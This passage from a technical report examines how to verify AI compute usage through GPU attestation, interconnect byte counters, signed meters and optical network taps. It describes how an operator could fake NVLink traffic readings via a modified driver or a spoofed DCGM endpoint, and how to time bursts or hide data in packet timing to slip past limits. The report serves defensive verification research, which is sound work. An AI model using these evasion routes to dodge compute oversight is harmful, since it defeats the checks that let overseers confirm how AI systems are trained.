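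Fleet Intelligence officially supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An operator with a cluster of H100s, which are Hopper GPUs, can therefore continuously send NVIDIA byte readings without any integrity check.

### Whether the signature covers a traffic count

The agent's source code gives no sign that it does. The reference page for the relevant code, pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026), lists seven fields for each item of evidence: the GPU's architecture, its certificate, the driver version, the evidence itself, the random number, the version of the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware) and a format version. The evidence field is an encoded block that presumably contains the signed report.

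NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the conclusions that the attestation software draws from that report. They cover signatures, certificates, firmware versions, the random number, the GPU's identity and whether its debugging features are on. The claim most relevant to the interconnect is an optional list of the GPU's physical connections to NVSwitch chips. This list could help a verifier confirm how a server is wired, but it contains no byte counts.

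A traffic count would also fit badly with the method, because NRAS compares each measurement with a fixed reference value and a byte count changes constantly. The signed report could contain other values that NRAS doesn't compare with anything, and NVIDIA's public documentation doesn't explain every measurement. But even if one of these values were a traffic count, it would be of no use to a verifier, who has no documented way to extract it.

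The traffic readings take a different route, from the GPU through the driver, NVML and DCGM to the agent, as NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows. The agent identifies itself to the service with a token, which is stored on the server, according to NVIDIA's *Usage*. The token shows that the sender is enrolled, but not that a reading came from a particular GPU.

Attestation on Hopper GPUs does not cover NVIDIA's kernel driver, although several claims have "driver" in their names. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum describes loading a modified version of the kernel driver and finding that the check still passed. A reply explains that the "driver" measurements are of firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The same is probably true on Blackwell.

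### A passing check and a false byte count

Suppose an operator runs the earlier training job, in which each Blackwell GPU sends 601 gigabytes over NVLink in every ten-second step, or about 60 gigabytes per second on average. The operator has modified the kernel driver to divide every NVLink reading by 100.

At 09:00 the service requests an attestation. The modified driver passes the random number to the GPU and returns the signed report untouched. The firmware is genuine, so NRAS returns a pass. At 09:01 the agent asks DCGM for the NVLink rate. The GPU supplies the correct figure, the driver changes it to 0.6 gigabytes per second, and every program after that passes on the false figure without any fault of its own. After a day, the verifier has these records for one GPU:

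| | Actual state | NVIDIA's record | Covered by the GPU's signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Genuine | Genuine | Yes |
| Random number | Fresh | Fresh | Yes |
| Kernel driver | Modified | An ordinary version number | Only the firmware it loads |
| NVLink traffic sent | 5.19 petabytes | 0.052 petabytes | No |

Another attestation at 09:02 wouldn't help, because the GPU would correctly sign the same facts about its firmware. The encrypted connection to NVIDIA wouldn't help either, because the number was already false when it entered the connection.

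The operator could falsify the readings without modifying a driver. The agent gets them from a DCGM host engine, whose address is set in `DCGM_URL`, so the operator could enter the address of a program that imitates DCGM and returns invented figures. The attestation would still pass because, according to NVIDIA's *Command Reference*, NVIDIA's attestation tool normally collects its evidence through NVML. The operator could also rewrite the agent, whose source code is public. A customer can read that code to check what an unmodified agent sends, but the code doesn't show an outsider whether the operator is running one.

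To authenticate the count, a verifier would need either a signature on it from the GPU itself, as proposals for signed meters suggest, or proof that all the software between the GPU and the agent was genuine. The forum user points out that part of that proof could come from the server's main processor, which can attest to the software it runs, potentially including the kernel driver.

### Counters under confidential computing

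Main processors already offer this kind of attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. The customer's software and NVIDIA's driver run in a virtual machine whose memory the host can't read or alter, and the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with that virtual machine. If a verifier had approved the virtual machine's contents and could confirm through attestation that nobody had changed them, they would have much better grounds for trusting the driver's figures.

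But NVIDIA disables performance counters in confidential mode to prevent side-channel attacks, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote maintenance, can normally read a GPU's performance counters, but in this mode it receives only anonymous information about the card's health. NVIDIA's profiling tools also don't work in Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*.

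NVIDIA writes that "all performance counters" are off in confidential mode but doesn't list them, so it isn't clear whether they include every NVLink byte count. The white paper refers to the counters that developers' profiling tools use. DCGM's profiling rates are therefore probably unavailable, but NVML's ordinary throughput fields may not be covered. An engineer could find out by running a known transfer in that mode and trying to read both kinds of field.

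NVIDIA also provides a development mode, CC-DevTools, in which the counters work.

| | Confidential mode off | Fully on (CC-On) | CC-DevTools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Available | Disabled | Available |
| Driver inside a protected virtual machine | No | Yes | Yes, with weaker protection |
| Attestation through Fleet Intelligence | Blackwell and newer | No | Presumably no |

The last row comes from NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, which limits the service's attestation to systems that are not in confidential mode. Customers who use confidential mode can still run NVIDIA's attestation themselves. NVIDIA's descriptions of CC-DevTools conflict on how much protection remains. The H100 announcement describes it as having "security protections disabled", while Nertney and Mandakolathur write in their white paper that all the encryption stays on and only the counters become accessible.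 If the white paper is right, CC-DevTools is the closest existing match to what a verifier needs, though the GPU would still not sign the count.

Customers would have good reason to object, given how much Zhang and colleagues could infer from NVLink activity. An operator who switches on confidential mode therefore has a legitimate explanation for missing readings, so a verifier couldn't treat their absence as evidence of concealment.

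The conflict depends partly on how detailed the readings are. Encrypting the link, as Blackwell GPUs can for NVLink in confidential mode, doesn't prevent a verifier from counting bytes, because counting them doesn't require seeing the data. A daily total would also reveal far less about a model than a reading every second. It would still give some indication of how much training a company was doing, which the company might want to keep secret and the verifier might be there to find out.

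### Attestation for network cards and switches

Several of NVIDIA's network devices can produce similar signed evidence. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 card and the sixth-generation NVLink switch chip. NVIDIA publishes reference values for their firmware, so a verifier can write its own checking program without relying on NVIDIA's service.

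NVIDIA's attestation tool also accepts NVSwitch chips. In some older servers, separate security hardware measures the switch chips. NVIDIA says the server's management controller then collects the results.

This would help against replaced switch firmware. If the firmware itself answered requests for InfiniBand port counters, a verifier could establish that genuine code had read the registers. But the reply is unsigned, so the operator could change the number before it reached the verifier. If a switch reports its counts through an operating system, the verifier would have to check the operating system too.

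NVIDIA publishes a full list of what the ConnectX-8 card signs. The latest version in its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has 51 numbered entries, of which 31 are reserved and empty. The other 20 contain firmware and configuration hashes, version numbers, the status of debugging permissions and device identifiers, but no port counters.

Three of those 20 entries have no published reference value, including a hash of the individual card's hardware configuration and a 92-byte block of debugging data. The format therefore already allows a card to sign values that NVIDIA can't predict. A 64-bit byte count would need only eight bytes, but NVIDIA would have to change the firmware to include it.

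## Design studies: cross-checks, network taps and purpose-built meters

Without a signed count, a verifier has to accept the operator's figures or measure the traffic another way. Researchers have suggested four approaches, which vary widely in price.

| Approach | Best case | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish existing readings | A shared archive for research | Mostly staff time | The operator can forge them |
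| Compare both ends of a link | Faults and accidental resets show up | Very little, since the counters exist | One operator usually controls both ends |
| Have the device sign its count | Readings a verifier can trust from a distance | Years of work, with the manufacturer's help | Current devices lack the firmware and the physical protection |
| Tap the network cables | A measurement the operator's software can't change | From under 0.01% to about 1.5% of the data centre's cost | Taps miss traffic on copper links inside a rack |

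### How accurate a byte count has to be

Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the bandwidth between groups of GPUs, and checking that limit is the clearest use for a trustworthy byte count. Their example uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. During much of its training, each group of 128 GPUs held one copy of the model. Every 6.2 seconds, a group had to send about 812 gigabytes of gradients and receive as much back, an average of 131 gigabytes per second each way. A group of the same size answering questions would take in about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than in training.

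An operator trying to evade the limit could use DiLoCo, a training method in which each group trains alone for many steps before exchanging its changes with the others, and could also compress what it sends. Scher and Thiergart allow for exchanges 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller. Training then needs 13.1 megabytes per second, still about 150 times as much as inference. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold.

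*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the idea with ordinary Ethernet counters on two servers, each with two A100 GPUs. The software read the counters every 15 seconds.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Training, with an exchange at every step | About 1 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, with an exchange every 500 steps | None, then bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
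| Answering text questions | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kB/s |

DiLoCo cut the total from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still far exceeded the 1 MB/s alarm threshold. The researchers found that alarms based on volume, such as 2 gigabytes in an hour, were more reliable than those based on momentary rates, because an operator could time a burst to fall between two samples. A cumulative counter suits a volume alarm well.

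These thresholds wouldn't transfer directly to a larger system. An image service that sent 700 kB/s continuously would exceed 2 GB in 48 minutes. The researchers estimate that 72 GPUs running the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 MB/s for tokens alone.

Loading a model at full speed also exceeds the limit. Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load within Scher and Thiergart's limit, so they would allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A group could use that period to exchange gradients instead. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction, so separate counts for sending and receiving would help to distinguish it from gradient exchange.

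With gaps this wide, the count does not need to be very accurate. A 1.5% excess from packet headers makes no difference. Even a fourfold error from confusing units would rarely make training look like inference, though one uncounted cable or unnoticed counter reset could. The NVLink counters matter less here than the network counters because the limit applies only to traffic between groups.

The gap may not last. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded attempts, is mostly inference with a little conventional training. LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, so it exchanges less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method. A run small enough to fit in one group would never encounter the limit.

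Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale. He rates bandwidth limits built into chips as "speculative", the lowest step, and limits in the surrounding equipment as near-term. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment-based limits would take less than two years.

### Publishing the readings that exist

Under a 2026 proposal for a public observatory, publicly funded computing centres would publish their GPUs' readings and label each recording as training, inference or other work. The proposal suggests starting in Switzerland, where the Alps cluster has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips and researchers have trained an open model, Apertus. Public centres could supply labelled recordings from large machines. The companies with the largest training runs are unlikely to release labels, and individual researchers have only small machines.

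The inspiration is Galmon, a monitoring network that volunteers built within about two months of a week-long failure of Europe's Galileo navigation satellites in 2019. Galmon reconstructs the satellites' orbits and clocks from signals that anyone can receive. Nobody was faking those signals, and the satellites have to broadcast them to be useful, whereas a GPU's readings stay in the data centre until the operator releases them.

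By the proposal's own account, operators could alter, invent or replay their readings, and most volunteers would be operators nobody is worried about. A company could also cite its participation as a reason to avoid stricter checks.

The archive would still be cheap and useful for research. The proposal starts with power, temperature, clock speeds and similar readings, much like those Rahman and Tajdari used. NVLink and network byte counts would add more, since their classifier had neither. A public centre also knows what its own jobs sent, so it could publish the accuracy test that these counters still lack.

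Labelled recordings would help a verifier more if they came from the operator under inspection. Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code, so they can confirm which job is running while they record power draw, network activity and other readings. The inspectors would train a classifier on those recordings and keep using it after their access ended. Scher and Thiergart call each job's recorded pattern a "signature", which is unrelated to a cryptographic signature.

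An operator would find the recorded pattern of one particular job harder to imitate than inference in general, because it is more specific. If training normally keeps a chip 40% busy and inference 20%, an operator could disguise training as inference by running it at half speed, a slowdown that a government might accept.

The arrangement is intrusive, though, because inspectors would need the code again for every new kind of job and, to prevent leaks, might have to live on site with little contact with their home country. The match also proves nothing if the operator can replay earlier readings.

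### Comparing the two ends of a link

Bytes that one port sends should appear in the received count at the other end of the cable. In the earlier training job, each network card sent 34.5 gigabytes every ten seconds, or 12.42 terabytes per hour. The table shows what a verifier would see after an hour if the card's counter and the switch port's counter both started at zero.

| What happened during the hour | Card: sent | Switch port: received | Does the comparison reveal it? |
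|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 12.42 TB | 12.42 TB | – |
| The card reset after 30 minutes | 6.21 TB | 12.42 TB | Yes |
| A script read the card's four-byte units as bytes | 3.11 TB | 12.42 TB | Yes, from the factor of four |
| A bad cable damaged one packet in 1,000 | 12.42 TB | 12.41 TB | Only with a tight tolerance |
| The server sent another 5 TB through a second card | 12.42 TB | 12.42 TB | No |
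| One command reset both counters after 30 minutes | 6.21 TB | 6.21 TB | No |
| The operator divided both readings by 100 | 0.12 TB | 0.12 TB | No |

(The bad-cable row assumes that the switch leaves damaged packets out of its count.)

Comparing the counters at both ends of a link needs no new hardware and works well for catching accidental errors, which rarely affect both ends in the same way. It offers little protection against a dishonest operator who controls both counters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their own monitor as "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls all of the measuring and reporting.

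Thousands more counters wouldn't expose an operator who divides every byte count by 100. A verifier could require the traffic into every switch to match the traffic out of it, after allowing for multicast and for sums that the switch computes. But the reduced counts would still match, because these checks only compare byte counts with each other.

To detect a uniform reduction, the verifier needs a measurement of something other than traffic, such as power. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes, and that an attacker would have to falsify every independent source to avoid detection. If a cluster drew full power while its ports reported a hundredth of their usual traffic, the verifier would have a reason to inspect it, but not proof of underreporting, because some jobs compute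 a lot and send little.

The two ends of a link provide independent evidence when they have different owners. For example, a telecoms company may own the router at the far end of a data centre's external connection. Inside a cluster, the verifier would have to install and guard its own switch to get such evidence.

### Signing the count

A signature over the number alone wouldn't make a count trustworthy. A network card would have to sign these items together:

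- its identity and the port number
- the direction and unit of the count
- the current count, taken directly from the register
- a session number, which rises by one at every reset
- the final count of the previous session
- a random number that the verifier has just sent

The card would keep the session number in permanent memory and never lower it. Resets are rare, so this would cause little wear.

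Suppose the verifier's last reading was 40 terabytes in session 11. The next reading is 5 terabytes in session 12, with a final count of 47 terabytes for session 11. The card sent 12 terabytes between the two readings, 7 before the reset and 5 after it. If the next reading had come from session 14, the verifier would know that sessions 12 and 13 had also taken place and could ask for their signed final counts. If the operator had deleted those records, the verifier would know they were missing.

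A sudden power cut is harder to handle. If the card saved its count only once an hour, each cut could hide up to an hour's traffic, or 12.42 terabytes in the example job. The session number would still reveal the cut, and hourly power cuts would soon prompt an inspection.

The quickest route would probably be new firmware for devices that already sign attestations, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card, though the manufacturer would have to write and sign it. Petrie and Aarne warn that some devices are vulnerable to an attacker who disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature.

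Their own proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), is more ambitious. A small processor with a publicly auditable design monitors the AI chip, inside an enclosure that shows or reacts to tampering. The processor checks locally whether the operator has followed agreed rules and signs a certificate if they have, so details of the model need not leave the site.

The processor could read the chip's existing performance counters, but Petrie and Aarne prefer to place it on the data path, as an "interlock" that everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through. There, it wouldn't have to rely on the chip's own counts. A modified network card could serve as an interlock for traffic between servers, but it would miss traffic that stayed on NVLink.

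An interlock could also measure how much computation went into a single run, which no port counter can do. Whenever its chip powers up, each interlock starts a new session and counts the chip's operations from zero. Before sending any data, it sends a log of all the sessions that could have contributed to that data, with an operation count for each. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log and, for sessions it already has, keeps the higher count.

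For example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, a correct total of 3,000. If the chips passed on only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with a gradient. An operator could try to pass off the results of an earlier run as ordinary outside data, so an auditor would have to check large inputs or the system would have to delay them, perhaps for months.

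The silicon for all this would be cheap. Ansari cites a design for 10,000 tiny licence-checking blocks that would together take up less than 1% of an H100. Time is the bigger cost:

| Estimate | Development | Replacing older chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Study cited by Ansari | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |

Both estimates are for hardware inside the AI chip or on its circuit board, and Petrie and Aarne count theirs from the day the manufacturer begins work. Parts that operators add to existing machines could arrive sooner. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the second-lowest category on his scale.

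Signing a count also protects it only while the key stays secret. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably break into the best enclosures available today. For checking past behaviour, however, they think it is enough that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise treats tamper-proof measuring devices as much harder to build than tamper-evident ones.

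### Taps on optical cables

A network tap copies traffic from a cable without relying on the machines at either end. On an optical fibre, a glass splitter can divert perhaps 10% of the light to the verifier's equipment and let the rest continue. The operator's drivers, management keys and reset commands have no effect on the splitter.

The splitter can't count bytes by itself. An optical Ethernet link transmits filler when it has no data to send, so the verifier's equipment has to decode the signal and find the packets. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes doing this with FPGAs (reconfigurable chips). The German stock exchange already uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to record trading traffic. Cankaya's cost estimates depend heavily on where the taps go.

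| Position | Traffic that the taps cover | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Everything that enters or leaves | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, model loading and saved copies of models | 0.3–0.5% in the main estimate; 0.6–0.75% in the detailed calculation |
| Optical links between GPUs | Random samples of gradients and other exchanges | 0.2–1.5% |
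| Copper links inside a rack | None, without the manufacturer's help | No estimate |

Taps at the edge are cheap because text needs little bandwidth. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs serving a DeepSeek model would produce about 385,000 tokens per second. With 250 bytes of overhead per token, that is less than one gigabit per second. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya's design allows for 100 times the expected traffic, and the parts cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for a data centre of that class.

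*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed for this position. The gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves the cluster and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data and must produce it if challenged. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

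Splitters on the gateway's output let the operator confirm that the gateway sends only hashes, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also uses taps as its default source of evidence and avoids mutually trusted chips. But the gateway doesn't monitor traffic between GPUs. It is meant to stop the results of a hidden job from leaving the site, and it can't show that no such job took place.

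Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* notes that a designer first has to choose what to hash, from the whole packet down to its payload. The designer of a tap that counts bytes has to make the same choice, and the tap's total will match the port's counter only if both count the same parts of each packet.

The links between GPUs carry far too much data to record. For one unit of 256 GPUs, Cankaya puts the capacity of the links to other units at 204.8 terabits per second. Cankaya proposes fitting every link with a splitter but connecting the decoding equipment to only one link at a time, chosen at random. This would cost about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million.

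Such thin coverage could still reveal a training run in a cluster that should be running only inference. Suppose the hidden job uses 8 of 256 links and sends a burst every ten seconds, and the sampler moves to a random link every second. Each burst then has at least a 1 in 32 chance of being sampled, and the chance of missing all 360 bursts in an hour is about 1 in 90,000.

Several engineering problems remain:

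- Fast optical links have little light to spare. Cankaya expects that diverting 10% would measurably increase failures across a large fleet. Diverting 5% is safer, but the tap's signal is then weaker and may need amplifying on the next generation of links.
- Multimode fibre, a cheaper type common on short links, is poorly suited to splitters. Replacing it and the modules at its ends would cost about 1% of the data centre, or 0.1% if the operator chose suitable parts at the start.
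- An operator could hide messages in the timing of packets or in unused header fields. Cankaya's rough estimate for a protected edge tap is 100 bits per second, and nobody has tested it on real data-centre traffic.
- Every cable has to pass through a tap, so the verifier needs inspections and cameras to find any that don't.

### Why NVLink is harder to tap

NVLink runs over copper cables inside NVIDIA's current racks, and copper has no equivalent of the glass splitter, so a tap has to receive the electrical signal, reconstruct the data and send it on. At current speeds, the signal's power may have dropped to about a thirty-thousandth of its original level.

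Cankaya considers two solutions. NVIDIA could modify its NVSwitch chips to copy samples of the traffic to a monitoring port. This would add no delay, but only NVIDIA could do it. Or the makers of retimers, chips that clean up and repeat a signal partway along a link, could add an output for the verifier. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each, and retimers for faster links would probably add more. Either solution would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

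Traffic from a run that stays inside one rack would therefore not pass through the optical taps. This is a limited problem with 72 GPUs, which would take about five and a half years to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the speed Konishi and colleagues measured on H100s. But Cankaya expects a larger NVLink system with 576 GPUs, which would take about eight months at that speed, and newer GPUs are faster. Google's AI chips already work in groups of more than 9,000, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could fit inside one group, with no traffic crossing a tap between groups. A signed count would be most valuable on NVLink, because the verifier has no good way to measure that traffic itself.

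### Auditing the counters with a tap

On optical links, a verifier could use a few taps to check many ordinary counters. The operator would submit the counts for every port before the verifier revealed which links it had sampled. If the operator had understated 5% of the counts, 100 random comparisons would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one understated count.

This is the same two-ended comparison, except that the verifier controls one end. Both measurements would have to cover the same bytes over the same period. Hour-long samples would be easier to match than one-second samples, but a single sampler would take more than four days to complete 100 hour-long comparisons.
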